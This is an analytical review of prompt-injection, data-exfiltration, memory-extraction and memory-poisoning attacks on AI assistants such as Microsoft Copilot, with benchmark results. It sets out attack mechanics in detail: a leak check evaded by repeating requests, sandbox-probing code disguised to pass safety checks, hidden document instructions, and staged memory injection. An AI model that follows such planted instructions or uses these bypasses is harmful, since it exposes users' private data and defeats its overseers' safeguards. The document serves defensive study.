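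Ravia also introduced the term "LLM scope violation" for cases where instructions from an untrusted source make a large language model (LLM) use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. On this view, an email from outside should not gain access to internal documents just because both are in the same context. Ravia compares the email to a program with few privileges that uses a more privileged program to fetch files for it, which is again the confused deputy problem.

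Ravia argues for a separate term because precise names help people build precise defences. Programmers had long known about buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. Defining one subtype, the stack overflow, helped them develop a specific protection, the stack canary. Willison does not think the pattern is new or needs its own name. He traces it to the familiar problem that models cannot identify which source their text came from.

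Willison is right about the cause, but the term "scope violation" suggests a useful check, which is whether outside text contains a request for internal data. The check is hard to apply because a supplier's harmless request to compare an offer with the current contract would also fail it. Such a request becomes harmful when the result goes to the supplier instead of the purchasing manager. A defence would therefore need to track where the data goes as well as inspect the email. Aim had a commercial interest in the term because it had developed a product that it said protected against scope violations.

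### Other ways in and out

Other attacks from 2025 and 2026 changed how the text entered or how the data left, but still depended on the model following the injected instructions. GeminiJack, a 2025 attack on Google's Gemini Enterprise, could start from a shared document, a calendar invitation or an email, according to The Hacker News. Screening only incoming email would have missed the attack when it came through a document or an invitation.

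ZombieAgent, a later variant of the 2025 ShadowLeak attack on ChatGPT, sends out stolen text one character at a time. According to The Hacker News, the attacker supplies a list of ready-made web addresses, one for each letter and digit and one for a space, and ChatGPT spells out the text by requesting them in order. A six-digit login code takes six requests. No single address contains anything private, so a filter that examines addresses one at a time would find nothing to remove.

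Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) demonstrates an attack on Copilot Personal, a consumer product. The victim clicks a link to Microsoft's genuine Copilot site that ends with a prompt. Copilot fills in the prompt and runs it immediately, as if the victim had typed it. Other AI services also offer this feature for convenience. The attack needs no retrieval to start, and a safeguard that labels emails and documents as untrusted would not catch a prompt that appears to come from the user.

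Varonis, which sells data-security software, said in January 2026 that Reprompt did not affect enterprise customers using Microsoft 365 Copilot. In June it published SearchLeak, an attack that used the same entry point in that product's Enterprise Search. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes how a single click could let an attacker steal data. The Next Web reports that the attack could reach emails, calendar entries and indexed files, and that filters for suspicious links were unlikely to flag the link because it led to a genuine microsoft.com address. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) notes that stolen emails could include login codes.

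SearchLeak also gave the attacker more choice over what to steal. In EchoLeak, the employee's question determined which private documents were in the context. According to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, the attacker's text in a SearchLeak link could make Copilot search for data the victim was allowed to see and put it into outgoing requests.

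Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published on 4 June, classifies SearchLeak as command injection. Expert Insights reports that Microsoft scored its severity 6.5 out of 10, partly because the victim has to click, while the US National Vulnerability Database judged that no user action was necessary and gave it 7.5. Microsoft still rated it critical on its own separate scale. A company that reviews flaws in order of score alone could put SearchLeak well below EchoLeak, even though SearchLeak let the attacker choose what to search for.

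### Attacks that continue as a conversation

An attacker who uses a single hidden instruction has to predict what data will be worth stealing. The Reprompt attack avoided this problem by letting the attacker's server send further instructions based on the data it received.

The attack first had to get past two safeguards. Copilot usually would not request a web address without a plausible reason, and it could remove private data from an address before using it. Varonis supplied a reason by presenting the request as part of a picture puzzle. It also found that the leak protection covered only the first web request, so it told Copilot to do everything twice. In a test with a made-up secret phrase, Copilot removed the phrase from the first request but sent it in the second. Varonis guesses that Microsoft limited the check to save time.

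Each time Copilot contacted the attacker's server, the reply contained a new instruction. In Varonis' example, the attacker used these replies to request the user's local time, then her location, all the information Copilot had about her, and a summary of her last conversation. The exchange could continue after she closed the Copilot tab. Inspecting the original link would not have revealed these later requests, because the server sent them one at a time.

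ChatMate brought this kind of loop to Microsoft 365 Copilot, with a person at the other end. In *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, Lahav (2026) describes how he developed it at Rubrik, a data-security company. Copilot sometimes answers a question by writing and running a small program, for instance to add up figures in a spreadsheet. The program runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that Microsoft had cut off from the internet.

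Lahav hid instructions in a Word document behind a white rectangle. When a victim uploads the document and asks Copilot to fill in some details, the hidden text makes Copilot run the attacker's code. Copilot's safety checks refuse code that visibly probes the sandbox, so Lahav disguised the code as a routine performance test. The code obtained administrator rights inside the sandbox, then used another flaw in Microsoft's cloud to take over the machine running the sandbox, which, unlike the sandbox, had internet access.

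At first this gave Lahav only the data that passed through the sandbox, such as uploaded documents. Then he realised that the connection could also carry text in the other direction. The hidden instructions told Copilot to treat the program's output as new instructions and to send its answers back to the program. An attacker could type a request, have Copilot carry it out with the victim's access to mail, files, calendar and chats, and read the complete answer before typing the next one, until the conversation reached its maximum number of turns. Lahav calls this remote prompt execution, after remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs on someone else's computer. He acknowledges that Reprompt's loop is closely related.

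The evidence for ChatMate is incomplete because Microsoft had fixed the flaws before Lahav recorded his final demonstration, so he simulated the internet connection to the attacker. He says the rest of the recording was real. In the demonstrated attack, the victim also has to upload the file herself, which EchoLeak does not require. Lahav argues that any other form of prompt injection could start the chain, such as EchoLeak's email or Reprompt's link, but Microsoft had closed both of those by the time he published. The isolation between customers prevented him from reaching other companies' workloads from the machine he had taken over.

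Lahav's own account suggests that the attack was hard to develop. He combined five separate weaknesses, got stuck and left the project for about a month before he found the way out of the sandbox. Microsoft paid him $48,000 for the discovery. In *Phantom Keystrokes*, Rubrik's summary for business readers, Fiehler (2026) calls the attack "relatively easy to do". It would have been much easier for an attacker who had obtained the finished chain than it was for Lahav, who had to build it.

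Microsoft's *CVE-2026-32193 Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) credits Lahav but does not mention Copilot. It describes a flaw in a cloud service that companies use to run their own software, and includes an instruction for customers to install an update. Security teams that followed only Copilot advisories would have missed it, and even those that read it would not have learned that the flaw could expose employees' mail through their assistant.

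### The Microsoft cases compared

The table lists the four attacks on Microsoft's assistants. Security companies reported all four, and no case includes evidence that criminals used the attack.

| | EchoLeak | Reprompt | SearchLeak | ChatMate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made public | June 2025 | January 2026 | June 2026 | August 2026 (summary in July) |
| Product | Microsoft 365 Copilot (enterprise) | Copilot Personal (consumer) | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search (enterprise) | Microsoft 365 Copilot (enterprise) |
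| Entry point | Email | Link containing a prompt | Link containing a prompt | Word document |
| User action needed | Ask Copilot a question that retrieves the email | Click the link | Click the link | Upload the document and ask Copilot to work on it |
| Data reached | Anything in the context | Personal details, files, past conversations | Emails, calendar entries, indexed files | Mail, files, calendar and chats open to the user |
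| Way out | Image request relayed by Teams | Repeated web requests | Outgoing requests, apparently through Bing's image service | Internet connection of the machine under the sandbox |
| Fix | May 2025 | January 2026 | By mid-June 2026 | March and April 2026 |
| Evidence of real use | Microsoft lists it as not exploited | None reported | None reported | Microsoft lists the underlying flaw as not exploited |

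The date of the Reprompt fix comes from TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026). The route by which SearchLeak sends data out is inferred from ThaiCERT's advice that administrators look for unusual connections to Bing's image addresses.

### Closed routes and recurring obedience

Microsoft closed the published route in all four cases, but a related one could remain open. The list of permitted image sources that Ravia published in June 2025 included both Teams and Bing. If SearchLeak relied on Bing's inclusion in that list, the fix after EchoLeak blocked one trusted Microsoft service from sending data out but not another.

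In every case, Copilot carried out instructions the user had not knowingly given. A further flaw, from March 2026, did not require Copilot to send data out automatically. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot+28* (2026) describes how instructions hidden in files or emails could shape Copilot's summaries and lead the reader into a phishing attack, in which an employee who trusts the summary might hand over the data herself. Microsoft catalogued another Copilot flaw, CoSnitch, in 2026. In January 2026, The Hacker News also listed injection flaws that could leak data from Slack AI, Notion AI, Anthropic's Claude Cowork and several other products.

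Hostile text did not always work in these cases. Varonis' first, direct attempt to extract data failed. In rare cases, Copilot unpacked Lahav's disguised code to examine it and then declined to run it. Researchers publish successful attacks but seldom count failed ones, so these cases cannot show whether attacks are succeeding less often. More than a year after EchoLeak's discovery, however, skilled people who could keep revising their attacks still found versions that worked.

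Microsoft's answer is defence in depth: several layers of protection, so that the failure of one is not enough for an attacker to succeed. CyberMaterial reports that, after Reprompt, Microsoft said it was continuing to strengthen these measures against similar exploits. EchoLeak had already encountered several such layers: the injection classifier, the link filter, the list of permitted image sources and Copilot's references to its sources.

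When an attacker works on each safeguard until finding a way past it, the total effort is closer to the sum of the work needed to defeat each one. Aim took this approach, and some of its bypasses, such as the alternative link notation, then worked reliably. Arguments for layered safeguards often multiply their failure rates instead. If four safeguards each stopped 90% of attacks independently, only one attack in 10,000 would pass all four. That calculation describes an attacker who sends many fixed attempts and hopes that one gets through.

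That work still protects customers. An attack that needs several steps to succeed fails when the vendor blocks any one of them, and Microsoft could fix EchoLeak on its own servers without waiting for thousands of companies to install an update. Restricting where an assistant can send data is also easier than detecting hostile wording, because a company can list the permitted destinations but not every sentence the model might obey. However, such a list fails if a permitted service forwards requests to other addresses, as Teams did.

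## How the memory store itself leaks, with and without an attacker

EchoLeak and the later attacks on Copilot took documents and mail from connected repositories. An assistant's persistent memory can leak even when nobody reaches the documents behind it. Anyone who gets the assistant to repeat the purchasing manager's stored note about ending the packaging contract in March, for example, learns the main point of a long legal file without opening it. An attacker may extract such notes, but an assistant can also reveal them during ordinary work, to a colleague or in a letter to the wrong person.

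### Extraction by query

Some agents keep one memory for all their users, so that an answer to one user can serve as a worked example for another. Each record typically holds a user's request and the agent's answer. When a clinician asks about a patient's treatment, the agent therefore stores information about the patient's illness in the same memory it searches when answering other users.

Anyone allowed to talk to the agent can try to extract these records by asking for them. According to Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Isolated but Exposed*, most such attacks combine two parts in one message. The first is an "anchor", a topic such as diabetes that makes retrieval bring the closest stored records into the context, and the second is a command to repeat the retrieved text word for word. The attacker then changes the anchor and asks again. Login checks don't prevent this, because the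 attacker is an authorised user.

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes laboratory tests of MEXTRA, a Memory EXTRaction Attack, on two agents. The tests were black-box, meaning the attacker had no access to the agents' internal workings. The researchers also automated the writing of the prompts, with versions for attackers who know more or less about the agent.

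Each request returns only a few records. If it returns $k$, then $n$ requests recover at most $nk$, and fewer when the same records come back. For example, twenty requests that return five records each can expose at most 100. An attacker who knows how the agent measures similarity can reduce this repetition by choosing anchors that overlap less. Gao and colleagues describe other attacks that need less knowledge because they use the records already recovered to pick the next anchor.

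An attacker can also extract information from an agent's memory through other agents. In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues place synthetic personal details in one agent's memory, have an attacker try to extract them over several rounds of conversation, and compare how much leaks when they change which agents talk to each other.

### Isolated memory and a malicious tool

Gao and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mem0 tie each user's memories to a unique identifier. A user's queries then retrieve only that user's own records, so they can't be used to extract anyone else's. MEXTRA therefore mainly threatens agents that companies build themselves around a shared memory store.

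SPORE, an attack that Gao and colleagues developed in 2026, gets around isolation because it steals memories through a tool rather than through a user. The agent calls the tool for some ordinary purpose, such as a weather forecast. The tool's reply becomes the agent's next input, and many memory systems automatically search for memories related to that input, so the reply can steer which memories they retrieve. If the model then includes those memories in its next call to the tool, they go to the attacker. A milder form of this leak needs no attacker, since an assistant that books a medical appointment may pass stored health details to the booking service without asking.

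The SPORE attack gives its command once, leaves it in the record of the current session, and sends only topics from then on. Repeating the command in every reply would distort the search, because it changes the embedding of the whole text. Replies about health and finance should retrieve different records, but with the same long command attached, they retrieve many of the same ones. SPORE chooses its topics to reach parts of the memory it has not yet searched.

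The other obstacle is the limit on tool calls, which agent frameworks commonly set at 5 to 20 per user request. Before reaching it, SPORE leaves an instruction in memory that resumes the extraction later, even if the user doesn't call the tool again.

In simulations with agents running on GPT-5-mini, SPORE recovered 47.0% of the stored records after the user triggered the tool 20 times, and 80.0% when the user could trigger it without limit, which Gao and colleagues treat as an upper bound. The 47.0% figure is more worrying, because an employee who uses a tool once every working day triggers it 20 times in about a month. When the tool requires users to sign in, the attacker can also match the records to a named person.

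The attacker still has to get the tool into the company. Gao and colleagues assume a developer who publishes it on a third-party platform and can change its server's behavior after customers connect it, so reviewing an outside tool once and then leaving it connected gives little protection. A company that allows only its vendor's own connectors is harder to attack this way. GPT-5-mini is also a small model, and a stronger one might refuse the command more often.

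### One user's content in another user's answer

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a hypothetical leak with no attacker. A research group shares an agent that saves useful methods in a common "playbook". One member runs crystallography experiments, and the agent stores her methods and parameters. When a colleague later asks what the group is doing, the agent summarises the playbook and reveals her unpublished work.

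One remedy is to share general know-how and keep personal details private. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) proposes a memory system along these lines, which separates reusable experience from each user's preferences. That would keep one employee's preference for short emails from reaching her colleagues, but it would not help the crystallographer, whose reusable experience is confidential. The paper calls for consent and safeguards against unintended sharing in real deployments.

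People also disagree about what is private. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) accounts for this in its test by taking each user's privacy labels from survey responses, so the same category of fact can be private for one person and not for another. The test hides personal details in ordinary project files, such as a half-completed loan application in a file with a neutral name. It then records whether the agent opens the file and whether the details reach the text passed to the memory writer, the user's own memory, or someone else's memory. A company could use the same method to find the step where its own assistant fails.

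Training is part of the problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* says that most models learn from conversations with a single user and get no practice in tracking who may know what. It cites leakage rates of roughly 40% when models summarise meetings for several parties, even with explicit privacy instructions, and says long conversations make the failure worse.

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark led by the business-software company ServiceNow, measures leakage between colleagues in 265 invented workplace scenarios. It labels each fact by whether the task needs it and who may see it. To schedule a meeting, for example, the assistant needs to know that someone is busy from 10 to 11, but not that she has a medical appointment. The agents work with no memory, private memory, one shared memory, or both private and shared memory.

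Adding memory made the agents better at leaving out facts the task did not need, but also led them to expose more facts to the wrong colleagues. They were also more likely to pass on a private fact when it looked relevant to the task. Every scenario has a solution that reveals nothing private, yet each design that reduced violations also made the agents less useful. Some violations are open to dispute, because human annotators agreed with only 80.6% of the benchmark's labels on who may see a fact.

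Access rules on a shared store can fail as well. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports a test, dated 30 May 2026, in which semantic search returned memories from outside the permitted scope in 43.9% of 164 attempts. Fetching an entry directly by its identifier, with a key for the whole customer account, succeeded in all 164. Search also missed 14.3% of 28 entries it should have found. None of 80 attempts to cross from one fleet (a group of agents) to another succeeded, but a test that small could miss a leak rate of a few percent.

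Ownership checks may prevent shared stores from leaking between users. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemLeak, a set of experiments with synthetic users in which a pooled search returned other people's entries. Any one of several ownership checks blocked the leak. But an ownership check cannot detect one member's secret in an entry the team shares on purpose.

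### Contamination between users

Information an assistant stores from one user can harm another without revealing a secret. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital employee who tells a shared agent that by "last year" she means the past 12 months. The agent stores this definition. When a colleague later asks for last year's patient count, meaning the previous calendar year, the agent applies her definition and gives him the wrong number without mentioning the assumption.

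The experiment used 34 such conventions, all harmless in their original context. Each concerned the meaning of a word, a way of processing data, or a working procedure. The researchers paired each convention with up to three later tasks from other users and ran every pair three times with GPT-4o. Two of the test sets, MIMIC-III and eICU, contain hospital records, and in these the agent used a shared memory of earlier solutions. The third simulated a Slack workspace in which the agent saw everyone's earlier conversations.

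| Test set | Changed results | Changed results after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 60% | 41% |
| eICU | 71% | 33% |
| Slack workspace | 57% | 6% |

For the last column, a model rewrote each interaction before storage to remove personal conventions. This worked well on conversations. In the hospital tests, however, the stored solutions included code, and the model removed a convention from the text but left it in the code, which the agent then copied.

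Yang, Li and colleagues measured how often contamination causes failures once a conflicting convention exists. They wrote conventions that would produce errors if reused, chose related later tasks, and kept only tasks the agent solved correctly without contamination. Their results therefore can't support their claim that contamination is prevalent, because nobody knows how often employees create such conflicts. On eICU, though, 98% of the contaminated failures were wrong answers that raised no error, so a company could have this problem for a long time before noticing.

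### A true memory in the wrong setting

Per-user memory prevents leaks between colleagues, but the assistant can still tell an outsider a fact it should have withheld. Doing so violates what Helen Nissenbaum calls contextual integrity, the principle that sharing information should follow the norms of the setting in which the person disclosed it. For example, an assistant can appropriately include a patient's blood pressure in a message to her doctor, but not in one to her landlord.

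*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Meta with ten synthetic people. Each had about 147 personal attributes in memory and about 46 writing tasks, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease. The model saw all the person's memories with every task. On average, a message needed about 7 attributes, while about 84 would have been inappropriate to include.

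GPT-5 labeled each combination by judging it from the viewpoint of three kinds of people, ranging from very strict about privacy to unconcerned. The benchmark scored only the combinations on which all the judgments agreed. Another model then checked which attributes each message stated in full.

The main measure is a worst case. Let $A$ be the attributes that the person should withhold in at least one task, $T_a$ the tasks in which she should withhold attribute $a$, and $y_{t,j}$ the model's $j$-th message for task $t$. With $R(y,a)=1$ if message $y$ reveals $a$, and 0 otherwise,

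$$\text{Violation@}n=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\ \max_{t\in T_a,\; j\le n} R(y_{t,j},a).$$

An attribute counts as leaked if even one message reveals it in the wrong place. Completeness is the average share of necessary attributes that the messages included. The results below are for five messages per task.

| Model | Violation@5 | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
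| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 44% | 54% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 47% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

The 25% for GPT-5 is the share of attributes that leaked at least once across all runs, not the share of messages that leaked something. It was 0.1% for a single task, 9.6% over 40 tasks with one message each, and 25.1% when every task was run five times. It would have stayed at 9.6% if GPT-5 had leaked the same attributes on every run, and reached about 40% if every attribute had had the same independent 9.6% chance of leaking on each run. The result lies between these, so some attributes leak repeatedly and others more or less at random. For a person who sends one message per task, 9.6% is the more relevant number.

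Messages from GPT-5 and Qwen-3 disclosed private details that the recipients had no clear need for. They gave a landlord the date of a suspended nursing licence, a human resources department the case number of a divorce, and an emergency room the amount of a withheld bonus. GPT-5 also had trouble choosing which details to share when the subject was relevant. It gave a financial aid office 81.7% of the financial details the office needed, but also 14.3% of those GPT-5 should have withheld.

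When told to protect privacy, GPT-5 leaked less but also left out more of what the recipient needed. Mireshghallah and colleagues see this as a fundamental trade-off, but their table suggests that models can improve on both, since GPT-5 leaked less than o3 and still included more of the necessary facts. In a comparison of two Qwen models, reasoning before answering also reduced leaks with almost no loss of completeness. But leaks increased as the memory store filled with more facts about a person that were inappropriate for the task, as happens in a real assistant's memory over months of use.

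The benchmark uses synthetic people, tests single messages without tools, and covers eight models, all from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5 may have had an advantage because it also wrote the labels. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) objects that many of the memories make sense only together and that a large part of the released data has no labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce. Some labels may have been left out deliberately, since about 56 of the 147 attributes in an average task have no agreed label.

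*Privacy Collapse* (2026) used CIMemories to test models after fine-tuning (additional training on chosen examples). Fine-tuning for helpfulness made a model more likely to share private details where they did not belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A company that fine-tunes a model for its own work could therefore unintentionally weaken the model's privacy protections. *BenchPreS* found that models that follow remembered preferences more faithfully also apply them more often in messages where they are inappropriate.

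Sorting memories by subject helps somewhat. *Mitigating Unintended Memory Use in LLMs via Structured Memory* reports that fixed subject groups reduced leaks between subjects in six of seven frontier models, and groups adapted to the content reduced them in all seven. Sorting should do less to prevent GPT-5's mistake with the financial aid office, because the necessary and private details were on the same subject.

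The obvious danger for an enterprise assistant is that it will reveal stored information in a draft to someone outside the company. The purchasing manager might ask for a friendly note to a supplier about the next delivery and get one that mentions the plan to end the supplier's contract in March. She can delete that sentence if she reads the draft, but not if the assistant sends routine mail by itself.

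### Memories that outlive a file or a permission

A stored note can outlast its owner's right to read the file behind it, as in the earlier example of the manager who changes departments. It can also outlast the file itself. If the legal department deletes its file on the supplier dispute, the manager's assistant may still have the note about March and can state the plan with no document left to check it against.

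Deleting the note may not be enough either. The same information can survive in a chat log, a summary, a search index or an entry that the assistant later merged with others. In the hospital experiments, cleaning the text before storage barely affected conventions that shaped a whole procedure. They still changed 41% of results on MIMIC-III, down from 44%, because the stored code preserved them. A deletion tool that searched only for the original wording would also miss such a copy.

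A company can test deletion by giving the assistant a unique, made-up phrase, deleting it everywhere the product allows, and then asking for it directly and indirectly. If the phrase comes back, deletion has failed. If it doesn't, the questions may have missed a remaining copy, so administrators should also search the memory store if the product allows it.

### The Copilot confidential-email fault

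In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot summarised emails that carried a confidential label. This was a labelling failure rather than a memory attack, because nobody injected instructions and the text came directly from users' mailboxes.

Companies can set a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that tells Copilot to leave out items with certain labels. But Microsoft admitted in a notice, quoted in Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards*, that labelled emails "are being incorrectly processed by Microsoft 365 Copilot chat". Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that Microsoft's advisory of 3 February blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* notes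 that sent messages presumably include whole threads, and therefore incoming mail.

Customers first reported the fault on 21 January. TechInformed reported that the fix had reached most affected environments by 20 February, but found no public figure for how many customers or emails were affected. When Office365ITPros tested the repaired policy, Copilot revealed that a labelled email existed but not its contents.

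The direct harm was probably small, because the affected folders were the user's own. But the policy was meant to keep this text away from the AI system altogether, and for some weeks it did not. Office365ITPros describes no case of Copilot saving a detail from one of those summaries to memory, but if it had, fixing the policy would not have removed that detail.

### Per-user, team and organisation-wide memory

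A memory shared by a wider group allows more of these leaks. The table covers systems that correctly enforce the boundary around each memory. SPORE's experiments tested isolated memory, so its entries for shared stores are inferred from how the attack works.

| Leak | Per-user memory | Team memory | Organisation-wide memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another user extracts records by asking | No | Yes, any team member | Yes, any employee with access |
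| A malicious tool extracts records | Yes, the victim's own | Yes, the team's, through any member who uses the tool | Yes, potentially everyone's |
| One user's content reaches or misleads another | No | Yes, within the team | Yes, across departments |
| A true memory goes to the wrong recipient | Yes | Yes, including facts about colleagues | Yes, including facts about other departments |
| A memory outlives its file or permission | Yes, for the user who kept it | Yes, also for members who could never open the file | Yes, for anyone with access |

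Per-user memory is the sensible default for anything the assistant picks up from mail, chats or restricted files, although each assistant then has to learn the same things separately. Organisation-wide memory makes sense for material every employee may already read, such as the holiday rules, provided that people choose the entries and the assistant doesn't add any from conversations.

Team memory is harder to judge because teams change. A new member can ask about everything the assistant stored before she arrived, including notes from documents she isn't allowed to open. Removing someone's access when they leave is simple if the system checks membership at every search, but their own assistant may already have copied information from the team's memory.

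## How false memories get written

An attacker can make an assistant store false information, which security researchers call memory poisoning. For example, a fraudster could try to get the purchasing manager's assistant to remember a new bank account for her packaging supplier, so that the next invoice is paid to the fraudster. Outsiders usually can't access the memory store directly, so they have to get the assistant to save the false information. How hard that is depends largely on how the product decides what to save.

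### Four channels into memory

Dash and colleagues describe four channels through which assistants write to memory. The channels differ in what triggers the write and what determines its content.

The simplest way to create a false memory is with an explicit instruction to remember something. The instruction triggers the write and supplies the words, which the assistant stores without judging whether they are worth keeping. A manager wants this when she types the instruction herself, but an email can contain one too, and the model may treat it as hers.

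Many assistants also have a standing policy in the system prompt to save relevant or important information. Anything the assistant reads during a task can trigger a write, and the model decides what fits the policy. Dash and colleagues found similarly vague wording in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. A supplier's new payment terms would clearly count as relevant, and the model could save false terms for the same reason.

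When the context fills up or a session ends, some assistants compress the conversation into a summary and keep it, a step called compaction. The model chooses the content under a compaction prompt, which usually doesn't include an instruction to separate what the user said from what came in with a document. An attacker can also influence the timing, because a long document can push the context over its limit while the hostile text is still in it.

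Finally, some assistants turn a finished task into a reusable procedure, or "skill". This can happen after an unfamiliar workflow, a recovery from an error, a correction by the user or a successful result, and the model judges whether the steps are worth keeping. If a document led the assistant to take a harmful step during the task, that step becomes part of the procedure.

Dash and colleagues trace these openings to nine weaknesses.

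| Weakness | Layer | Channels it opens |
|---|---|---|
| No firm boundary between instructions and data | Model | Explicit instruction |
| No reliable way to tell which source a passage came from | Model | Standing policy, compaction |
| Vague policy on what to save | Prompt | Standing policy |
| Compaction prompt that treats all sources alike | Prompt | Compaction |
| No check between the decision to save and storage | System | Explicit instruction, standing policy, compaction |
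| One context shared by text from all sources | System | Explicit instruction, standing policy, compaction |
| Compaction that outside text can bring on by its length | System | Compaction |
| No check on a new procedure before storage | System | Finished task |
| Self-improvement that builds on a poisoned procedure | System | Finished task |

The list counts one flaw twice. Dash and colleagues single out the missing check on procedures for its greater impact, but it is the same flaw as the missing check on other entries. Only two of the nine weaknesses in the table are limits of the language model. The other seven are in the prompts and software around it, which a vendor can change without waiting for a better model.

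### Visible commands and plausible facts

An attacker can exploit these channels with text that contains a recognisable command or with text that looks like ordinary business information. Dash and colleagues call the first a strong-signal attack and the second a weak-signal attack, and divide each into three classes.

Among strong-signal attacks, *explicit command insertion* puts an instruction to remember something into a document, or claims that the user prefers it. *Conditional command insertion* delays the write until the user gives a common answer such as "yes". The assistant summarises the document and asks the user an ordinary question, and when the user says yes, it also saves something the user never agreed to. *Salience-driven compaction poisoning* repeats a claim in several places and in different words, so that the model treats it as important when writing the summary.

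Attacks in the weak-signal classes contain no command to save anything. *Policy-conformant fact injection* states a falsehood as routine information. In one of the paper's examples, a document about office Wi-Fi names the attacker's website as the standard place to re-enter a password. *False precedent insertion* adds an invented record of a past task that supposedly went well and included a harmful step. *Skill-procedure insertion* manipulates a real task so that the procedure the assistant saves afterwards includes a harmful step.

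A filter can search for commands, but a false fact gives it little to detect. The wording of the Wi-Fi page cannot show whether the page is genuine, because that depends on the company's network. The distinction between commands and false facts is not entirely clean, though. Dash and colleagues count repetition as a strong signal, and their example repeats plain statements that contain no command.

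### What MPBench measured

Dash and colleagues tested these attacks with MPBench, a laboratory benchmark of 3,240 cases. In each case, a user gives the assistant a task that involves hostile content. After the session, a separate judge model checks whether the memory store contains the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. The assistant then gets a related question in a new session, and the judge checks whether the response reflects the stored instruction.

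The tests covered two open-source systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, both with default settings and the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. The average attack success rate was 50.46%, counting an attack as successful if its content reached memory. Among those successful attacks, the average retrieval success rate was 41.05%, which required the memory entry both to enter the context later and to change the response.

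Multiplying the two rates gives the share of attacks that passed both steps, which the table adds to the published figures.

| Attack class | Channel | OpenClaw: injected | OpenClaw: then took effect | OpenClaw: both | Hermes: injected | Hermes: then took effect | Hermes: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | Explicit instruction | 18.3% | 44.2% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 86.3% | 36.8% |
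| Conditional command | Explicit instruction | 67.9% | 13.8% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 92.8% | 70.5% |
| Repetition | Compaction | 45.1% | 11.3% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 69.9% | 59.5% |
| Plausible fact | Standing policy | 8.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
| False precedent | Standing policy | 31.7% | 11.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% | 26.0% |
| Skill procedure | Finished task | Not supported | – | – | 58.3% | 61.7% | 36.0% |
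| Average | | 34.3% | 17.4% | 5.3% | 66.7% | 64.7% | 42.7% |

The headline averages are the midpoints between two very different systems. About 5% of attacks on OpenClaw passed both steps, compared with about 43% on Hermes, although both ran on the same model.

Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to memory design. Hermes saves information more freely and compacts after only 2,200 characters, which is less than a page of text. It also puts its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the model searches for them. This would explain why two-thirds of the conditional commands reached OpenClaw's memory but few had any effect later.

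From this they conclude that assistants that write and retrieve memories more freely are easier to poison. Two systems are too few to establish a general rule, but the mechanism is convincing. It also puts much of the responsibility on the vendor. A company using Microsoft 365 Copilot, for instance, can switch memory off but cannot set stricter rules for what gets stored.

The absolute rates are harder to generalize to other products because the benchmark tested a single model and no commercial enterprise assistant. The email, Slack and web cases also presented the hostile text in a block labelled as untrusted data, not through the tool that would normally fetch it. A real assistant might not get such a clear warning.

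### From direct access to ordinary questions

In MPBench, the attacker can only place text where the assistant will read it. Earlier research on memory poisoning assumed attackers had far more access. AgentPoison, from 2024, assumed the attacker could write records directly into the memory store and get a trigger phrase into a later user's request. An attacker with that much access to a company's systems would probably have easier ways to attack it.

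MINJA, a Memory INJection Attack, removed both requirements. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who uses the agent like anyone else, by asking questions and reading the answers. The target is an agent whose users all share one memory, like those that MEXTRA attacked. In a hospital, the attacker's aim might be to make questions about patient $v$ return the data of patient $t$. This requires a stored record of the form

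$$\big(a_v,\ [\,b_{v,t},\ R_{a_t}]\big),$$

where $a_v$ is an ordinary question about patient $v$, $R_{a_t}$ is the reasoning that would answer it for patient $t$, and $b_{v,t}$ is a "bridging step" that links the two, such as a claim that one patient's data is now under the other's number.

The attacker builds up to this record gradually.

1. The attacker asks a question about $v$ and adds several sentences that lead the agent to the bridging step. The agent reasons accordingly and stores the exchange.
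2. The attacker asks again with slightly less added text. The records from earlier rounds now serve as examples, so the agent still produces the false step.
3. This continues until the question is completely ordinary and only the stored reasoning is wrong.
4. When a clinician later asks about $v$, the agent retrieves these records because the questions are similar, and copies their reasoning.

Dong and colleagues tested a hospital-records agent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent. The injection rate was above 95% in every setting and averaged 98.2%. Later questions produced the attacker's reasoning 76.8% of the time on average, ranging from 57.0% on one hospital dataset to 98.9% in the shopping test with GPT-4o.

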